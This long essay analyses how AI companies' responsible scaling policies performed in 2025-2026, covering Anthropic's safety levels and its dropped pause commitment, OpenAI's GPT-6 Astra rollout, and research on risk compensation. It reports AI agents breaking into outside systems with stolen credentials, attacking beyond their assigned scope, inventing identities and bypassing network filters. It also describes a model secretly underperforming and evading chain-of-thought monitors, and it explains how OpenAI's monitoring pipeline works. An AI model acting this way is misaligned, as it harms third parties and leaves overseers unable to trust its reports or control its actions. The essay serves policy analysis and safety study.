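| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology | Stricter security inside the company; monitoring of the model's own actions; limits on cyber functions | Some work paused from 7 August; rollout from 3 September |
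| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Treated as High in cybersecurity and biology | The same set as for the GPT-5.6 models | Released |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not | Those required at CB-1 | Released |

In several of these cases, nobody had shown that the model had the dangerous ability. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule the ability out, and it did the same with Astra in biology. According to OpenAI's safety report for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored above the warning line on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI thought two of those tests might have become too easy, and that laboratory studies might still change its conclusion.

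Acting before there is proof is sensible, since proof may come too late. But it weakens the step in the defenders' argument that relied on test results to settle disputes between people with different forecasts. Results that only fail to rule out danger settle much less, because a sceptic can still believe the model is harmless.

### Claude Opus 4 and AI Safety Level 3

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and released it under AI Safety Level 3. It had released all its earlier models under Level 2, training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting their weights against opportunistic thieves.

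Under the rule it had adopted in October 2024, Anthropic had to apply level 3 safeguards to Opus 4 unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company did not yet know whether the model needed that level. It applied the safeguards because it lacked evidence of safety, which is closer to what critics had asked for in 2023 than to the rule they feared.

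Anthropic could activate its AI Safety Level 3 protections without a long wait because it had started preparing early. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began when its most recent model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need the protections.

Anthropic used separate safeguards against misuse and theft. Its main concern about misuse was "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. It trained classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations, to block such answers as they appeared, and used more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreak attempts afterwards. Some users could get access without the blocking, so protection also depended on choosing those users well. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic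 limited outbound traffic to guard against theft of the model's weights. The weights are very large files, so limiting traffic slows down copying and makes a thief more likely to be caught.

This is almost exactly the sequence METR described in 2023. The case cannot show how Anthropic would have behaved if the classifiers had not been ready in May.

### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

Astra is a better test because its safeguards were not all ready when OpenAI needed them, but it is harder to interpret because OpenAI was already dealing with an accident that did not involve Astra. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI found that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw.

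After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet a stricter security standard. The standard included isolated test environments, limited network access, encrypted weights, and monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent.

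This was a partial pause, since work that met the standard could continue. OpenAI's April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework went further, calling for the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. In early August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and it was writing the new controls as it went, so an outsider can't easily tell whether that rule had taken effect.

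OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the new monitoring. Detectors examined the model's internal activity at every step and passed anything suspicious to automated investigators, which looked at the model's reasoning and actions. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggested that the model had broken a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it monitored.

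Many Astra projects were still on hold at that point, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the secure systems first. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said people could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). It restarted that run on 28 August.

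On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. The strongest evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

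OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. The company had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra carrying out attacks on its own.

For the first danger, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that used tricks to get help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration attack under the standard settings and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue.

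OpenAI addressed the second danger by extending its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra. The monitor can stop a task, but because it runs alongside the model, a harmful action may happen first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards can also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

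OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards were sufficient. Its leadership made the decision after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, using an internal report that the public has seen in summary. On 1 September the company announced that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, while its own automated testers were still running a new round of attacks.

### What the outside testers could not establish

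OpenAI gave several outside groups access to Astra before release, and published their findings and their reservations in the system card.

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. It made no overall claim about whether monitors would catch the model, but the tests it did complete were worrying. Monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and they have less to read if the model needs to write less down. The institute estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems with a "time horizon" of about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

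The institute also placed Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its assigned target and attacked others on the simulated internet. For example, it invented identities to persuade developers to accept malicious code. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet use, Astra attacked others in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute could not tell how far this influenced its behaviour. The results would be less alarming if Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation.

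Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test Astra. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning in about half of all samples showed awareness that it was being tested. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

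The outside evidence on hacking was also less clear than OpenAI's own. Irregular, a security company, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, its strictest category. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that wanted to avoid that rating could have used Irregular's result as an excuse.

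Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that would bypass Astra's safeguards without making the model much less capable. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure, which is evidence that the safeguards against misuse work. The unresolved doubts were mostly about what Astra might do on its own.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could evade monitors of its chain of thought under adversarial conditions, which mostly means when testers told it to. In one experiment, researchers instructed both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of the answers that Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

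A model that can deliberately fail tests without anyone noticing is a serious problem for any policy based on capability thresholds, because the developer learns what a model can do by testing it. Astra probably wasn't hiding its hacking skills, since it earned the highest rating. But the next model's biology score will be less reliable if that model can fail on purpose undetected.

OpenAI went ahead because its tests showed that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. I find this reasoning somewhat circular, since OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring on the basis of good behaviour in tests, which is harder to trust when monitoring is weaker and the model is more aware of being tested. OpenAI partly addressed this by excluding the cases in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misconduct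 than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence, but the exclusion could catch only awareness that a model put into words.

One commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, accepted that Astra was Critical but argued that several of OpenAI's claims about its alignment were unjustified and that some of its apparently better behaviour might be a warning sign. On 9 September, six days after the rollout began, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more fully that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

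Two months later, in November, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire began assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This could give the assessors enough time, if they see a model well before OpenAI decides whether to release it.

### When development stopped

Development also stopped several times in 2026, and usually for a reason other than a threshold.

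| When | What stopped | What led to it | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | Incident |
| Two weeks in summer | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in | Incident |
| From 7 August | OpenAI's work with Astra that fell below the new security standard | Tests that could not rule out Critical | Written threshold |
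| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The break-in and the Astra finding | Incident and threshold |
| Several weeks in summer | Anthropic's external hacking tests and riskier training environments | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Incident |
| September | OpenAI's training and tool use for its most capable models | Agents that got round restrictions | Incident |
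| 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope | Alignment test |

The Hugging Face break-in is awkward for defenders of thresholds. OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved as Critical, the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The company later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in, but its thresholds had not led it to use them in its own research. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not cover some evaluations.

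In a similar case, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, KTVU reported. At the end of August, the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Neither account describes a model crossing a capability threshold.

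GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October but shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU attributed the decision to safety concerns among the company's researchers. Neither account mentions a new capability threshold. However, OpenAI had written on 1 September that a model as capable as Astra needs a very high standard of alignment under the framework, so the framework may have contributed to the decision.

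The decision kept the model from the public. No crossing in the first table had that result, apart from the limits on Mythos Preview. But OpenAI had already built the model, so cancelling its release would only partly reassure someone who fears that the danger begins during development, as it did at Hugging Face.

The incidents may also have made the thresholds more effective. OpenAI was already tightening its security when it discovered that Astra might be Critical, and some of the same engineering served both purposes. Nobody knows how long the company would have delayed Astra without the incidents, so the 27-day delay doesn't show what the policy achieved on its own.

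### Two readings of the same record

A defender can say that the policies worked as promised. When dangerous abilities appeared or seemed near, safeguards were in place before the model's public release. When the safeguards were late, as with Astra, work stopped until they caught up. OpenAI accepted higher costs, slower research and annoyed customers, and limited the most dangerous functions to a small group. A rule meant to make safeguards keep pace with capabilities should produce a series of safe releases, so the releases don't count against the policies.

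A critic will notice how quickly each level became ordinary. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. By 22 September, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models at that level, with the safeguards it had used for the previous generation. It has also begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology, which means the model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. Many people would rather nobody built such a model, though planning for one is responsible. OpenAI has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists and is drawing up a list of possible safeguards.

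Familiarity isn't bad in itself. If the safeguards for High models work, reusing them is efficient, and a company that treated every release as an emergency would probably apply them less well. Critics need to show that familiarity lowered someone's standards.

Defenders and critics of responsible scaling policies would both expect companies to keep releasing models with safeguards in place, so another such release wouldn't show which side is right. A long, costly wait for a missing safeguard, with a competitor ahead and no recent scandal, would support the defenders. Evidence that a company had loosened a threshold or its required safeguards just before a model reached that threshold would support the critics.

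### Requirements changed shortly before a crossing

In at least one documented case, a developer loosened its security standard shortly before releasing a model under it. Anthropic's level 3 standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Opus 4. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to protect the model's weights against those insiders too before claiming to meet level 3. Outsiders do not know whether it could have done so, or how long it would have taken.

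Anthropic's reason, that it worried more about jailbreaks than stolen weights, is plausible, and the company published the change. But the argument would have been just as good a year earlier, when the company still had time to try to meet the original standard. Changing the requirement in the week before the release invited the suspicion that Anthropic had fitted it to the protection it already had. Two months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published as Opus 4 came out, accused the company of a wider retreat.

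The timing alone proves little, because Anthropic revises its policy so often that some revision will fall shortly before almost any release. It matters more whether a revision makes the approaching release easier, as the one in May 2025 did. Anthropic also removed its pause commitment two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Whatever the motive, this made every later release easier to justify.

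OpenAI also revised its rules around the time a model crossed a threshold, but mostly made them stricter. In August 2026, while Astra was still under restriction, it announced that it would extend the Preparedness Framework. It had already added requirements for monitoring, isolation and evidence of alignment. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its controls included sandboxed research environments, alignment tests before internal use and further protections at release.

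In the system card that put Astra below Critical in biology, OpenAI also retired two of the three tests it had used for that level and added three new ones. It set preliminary pass marks for the new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. The changes evidently did not hide a crossing, though changes at that point could have. Astra scored 0 per cent on the first retired test, against a threshold of 30, and 11 per cent on the second, against a threshold of 90. OpenAI also had a good reason to drop the first test, since some versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from a label left in the test files.

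OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it would not accept a further decline in its ability to monitor its models "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to demonstrate that they were aligned. It did not say what the limit was. If OpenAI publishes a figure before it tests its next model, outsiders will be able to see whether the company keeps to it.

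## What changed when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause?

One sentence in Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause under certain conditions. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the sentence, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstrips the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

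In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks all leading developers must do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic promised to campaign for the industry-wide measures but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

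| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its level 3 protections, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make novel weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as level 3 to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels |
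| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research; records of all critical development work; systematic alignment tests | A strong argument that leading states, malicious insiders (up to the chief executive) and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

The gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendations for the industry widens as models become more dangerous. For known weapons, the company expected to meet the industry standard itself. For AI that automates research, it expected to lead the industry in reducing risk but would not guarantee that the result was safe, and the old policy would have required it to stop at that point.

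### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

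This leaves out the case in which competitors are close and at least one is careless or merely secretive. Evidence about every competitor is also hard to get. With three such competitors and an independent 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each, Anthropic would have only a 51 per cent chance of getting it about all three. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that both the upsides and the downsides of these promises were "pretty low".

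Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the general commitment. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic made clearer that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. It also specified that the threshold for automated research means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. That is probably a higher bar, since progress also depends on computing power. Version 3.2 strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role in outside reviews, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4, effective 8 July, kept the appendix on competitors. The policy changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concern thresholds, governance, and the timing and redaction of reports.

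Version 3.1 added no obligation, because every company is already free to pause. Anthropic did use that freedom later in the year, when it halted some tests and training after security incidents and then postponed its next large training run.

### How an exception became the rule

The policies had always made some allowance for dangerous competitors. In 2023, Campos objected to METR's version, calling it the "white knight clause" because it lets a developer keep scaling on the grounds that its rivals are worse. Any developer can claim this, and those that sincerely believe it may be the hardest to stop.

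| Policy | When the developer may go on without the usual safeguards | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2023 proposal | Rivals' scaling is unacceptably risky, and the developer has exhausted other ways to prevent it | Tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic's version 2 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own, and press the American government to regulate |
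| OpenAI's April 2025 framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | No action by a rival is necessary | If it relies heavily on rivals' risks to justify going ahead, compare itself with them in a Risk Report and get approval from its board and the Trust |

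The three earlier texts allowed the developer to depart from its normal rule only for a particular reason. Mowshowitz pointed out that under version 3.0 Anthropic is willing to reach the thresholds first, before any rival has done so without safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen".

One advantage of the new rule is that Anthropic announced its position in advance, whereas a company invoking an emergency clause has to decide under pressure, with a valuable model waiting, whether the emergency is real. Anthropic also committed to saying when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. But METR's version would have given a much stronger warning than a passage in a regular report.

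### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

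The argument has to show that a lone pause would make the world less safe, not just that it would achieve little. Suppose four developers each impose a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, or nearly 8 per cent in total. If one pauses, the total falls to about 6 per cent, unless the pause makes the other three more dangerous. For the world to end up less safe, the risk from each of the three would have to rise by more than a third, to about 2.7 per cent. A pause by Anthropic would raise the risk that much only if Anthropic had a large influence on its rivals' safety.

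The argument is much stronger if most of the danger comes from whichever company first builds a certain kind of system. In that case, a pause mainly changes which company builds it first, and it is better for that company to be a careful one. Anthropic did not say which of these situations it had in mind.

### What Anthropic thought the policy had achieved

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic compared its old policy with its hopes from 2023 and listed three successes. It said the policy had led it to build better safeguards, especially the classifiers that block help with weapons. The level 3 standard as a whole had proved feasible to implement. The policy had also encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and the same principles had informed laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish their frameworks.

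Defenders had also expected the thresholds to create agreement about the danger, but Anthropic reported that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Government action had been slow, and a single company might be unable to implement the safeguards for later levels. RAND had written that its highest level of security, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, was "currently not possible".

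### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had argued in 2023 that a conditional pause could unite people who disagreed about the danger. In 2026 he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and that he had wanted the policies to prepare the way for regulation. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025, which makes it less likely that Anthropic dropped the commitment so it could proceed with Mythos Preview, the model it announced two months later.

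Karnofsky's strongest argument is that the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to find that models lacked the abilities that would trigger stricter requirements, or that safeguards were on track. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves by then, which Karnofsky thought impossible without a pause in development, potentially for years, or a comparable slowdown. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky had felt the pressure himself, though he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable call.

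If Karnofsky was right, a strict rule can make a company's risk assessments less honest. Removing the consequence of an alarming result, as Anthropic did, is one way to relieve the pressure to understate risk. Anthropic could instead have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. A law that halted development at a threshold would create the same pressure if the developer graded its own tests, so Karnofsky's experience is also a reason to use independent testers.

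Karnofsky did not rule out a unilateral pause in future, and said he had written a private document on when one might be right. He thought that pausing alone in the conditions of early 2026 would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its competitors. He also thought a proposal that everyone stop was more credible from a company near the front of the race, much as an offer of a draw in chess is more credible from the player who is winning.

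### The people who had relied on the promise

Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic should not pause merely because it had once said it would, and he thanked the company for admitting the change before it had a model to release. But he thought Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made future trust harder, between companies and between companies and governments. He argued that being right to break a promise does not excuse anyone from the consequences, and he called the rewrite the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government.

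In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a critic reported that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of the commitment to pause. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had acted on it.

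Those details matter to the charge that the policies legitimize scaling. If researchers who doubted whether anyone should build such systems joined or stayed at Anthropic because it had promised to pause, then the promise helped the company to scale before the company withdrew it. That would be direct evidence for the critics' claim about developers. The evidence so far consists of testimony about conversations and a general statement about careers, and it includes no named person who says they would otherwise have left.

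Others had never believed the promise. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had argued before the rewrite that the policy did not strictly require pausing and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Yudkowsky, who wants development stopped, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked where he had called it empty in advance.

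Hubinger, who had called the policies "pauses done right", wrote that people should give less weight to his original account of how they would help. That account depended on governments turning the policies into law, which he by now considered extremely unlikely. He saw version 3.0 as an attempt to achieve something through transparency instead.

### What justifies the policy without a pause?

If only the conditional pause kept these policies from being permission to continue, Anthropic needed another justification. Karnofsky argued that published goals and risk assessments would do more good than a pause no company would carry out. He did not believe that any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. A company that had adopted one for show would drop it when it became burdensome. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, comparing a company to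 a runner who does better by trying to beat a personal record than a world record.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of such goals, provides some early evidence. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all participants in its public reward programme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, using an automated system. This was a real research problem, and the company solved it ahead of its deadline. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

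The best example of a policy driving safety work still comes from the old version, under which the stated penalty for failure was a halt. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a policy very like it. He thought the embarrassment of missing a public goal had supplied most of the motivation and would continue to, but he called the question "very much an open" one.

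Disclosure could also weaken one part of the critics' charge, because a company that admits it cannot keep risk low by itself is hardly presenting the danger as manageable. Karnofsky expected regulators either to dismiss the industry-wide recommendations as empty talk, since the company making them does not promise to follow them, or to decide that they cannot leave safety to companies. He thought both conclusions were mostly true. One commenter complained that such an important admission came two-thirds of the way through a long post. Another wanted Amodei to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, and to stop treating political will as something outside the company's control. Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow the growth of capabilities partly met that second request.

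With no general duty to stop, much depends on who makes the decision. Mowshowitz called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and thought everything in it rested on trust. The main check on the argument that rivals are worse is the approval of the board and the Trust, which can appoint four of the seven directors. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts said commercial pressure could now affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The seven founders, acting together and with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said founders and employees could ally against the Trust in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests.

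By then, the campaigners had shifted their attention from the policy to AI that designs its own successors. More than 100 people protested against it outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day trading began, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, also condemned the company for racing to build such systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, said that "at this point, the companies are the problem" and wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with its competitors to get the practice banned.

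## Can safeguards lead developers to take more risk?

Safeguards that work could still put the public in more danger if they encourage a developer to build something riskier than it otherwise would. Researchers have studied two ways this might happen. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection makes an activity safer, or seems to. Moral licensing means feeling freer to do something questionable after doing something good.

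Risk compensation depends on people believing that a safeguard works, as when a driver brakes later because the car has better brakes. Moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to take more risk, doesn't require that belief. A driver who speeds home after giving blood may be licensing, even though the car is no safer. Similarly, a company's staff could feel licensed merely because the company had published a policy.

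### What happened when cars became safer

In the late 1960s, American regulators began requiring seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to work out how many lives this had saved. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), he recalled asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules. The actual death rate was no lower than the estimate. Peltzman concluded that safer cars had led people to drive more recklessly and have more accidents. The abstract of his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) is more cautious, describing evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

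Robertson (1977) reports in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that Peltzman thought more deaths among people outside the cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them. This part of his claim matters most for AI because it implies that a protection can move harm from the people who choose the risk to bystanders. Robertson pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants.

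Later studies mostly found a smaller response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the equipment's protection appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with better data and found little or no extra risk-taking. When Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed the field, most tests had found some extra risk-taking but had used aggregate data, which make it hard to tell how individual drivers reacted.

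Research on other protections has similar results. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the Covid-19 pandemic, found that risk compensation was "at best partial". *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review, reported that adjusting for possible risk compensation barely changed the estimated benefit of helmets. But individual studies disagree. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one in which men, but not women, cycled faster when wearing a helmet.

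Motor racing is a rare case in which drivers took enough extra risk to cancel out the benefit of safety measures. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One between 1963 and 1973 and estimated that safety changes, on average, left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

### When do people compensate?

*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an early argument that better brakes do not in themselves make driving safer. They shorten the distance a car needs to stop, but the driver soon learns the new distance and keeps the same relative margin. This happens only if the driver notices the improvement, gains something by driving faster, is free to do so, and had been holding back for fear of a crash. Someone stuck in traffic, for example, will not speed up because of better brakes.

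Formula One drivers meet all these conditions. They know their cars well, they win by being faster, and they choose how hard to push. They also responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them. Drivers cannot feel that protection on the track as they can feel better brakes, so well-informed people can evidently take more risk in response to a safeguard they have never needed.

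AI developers resemble racing drivers more than commuters. They build the safeguards themselves, earn more if their model is better than their competitors', and decide what to train and release. But a racing driver who misjudges the danger may die, while most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm do not work for the developer. Developers are therefore likely to accept more risk in the first place. They may also be less likely to take additional risk when safeguards reduce the danger, because someone who was ignoring a danger has no reason to act differently when it decreases.

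### Can a good deed excuse a bad one?

In an experiment on moral licensing, Monin and Miller (2001) first gave some participants a chance to reject openly sexist statements. These participants were then more willing than others to say that a job in a male-dominated field would suit a man better.

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect of d = 0.31. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. At 0.31, a random person who has just done something good has about a 59 per cent chance of behaving worse than a random person from the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) estimated almost the same average effect.

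The true effect is probably smaller. Blanken and colleagues found that published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that some weaker results were never published. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* used two statistical methods to correct for this. One gave an effect of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the other gave 0.18, which would reduce the 59 per cent to about 55. The first method may have corrected too much and the second too little.

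Tests planned in advance are less prone to this problem. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, reports that Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, reproduced Monin and Miller's result with a smaller effect. A meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), tested a preregistered prediction that the effect would be larger when other people were watching. As its title indicates, being observed did make a difference. Licensing may therefore depend heavily on reputation, which is a reason to take it seriously for safety policies, since companies publish them.

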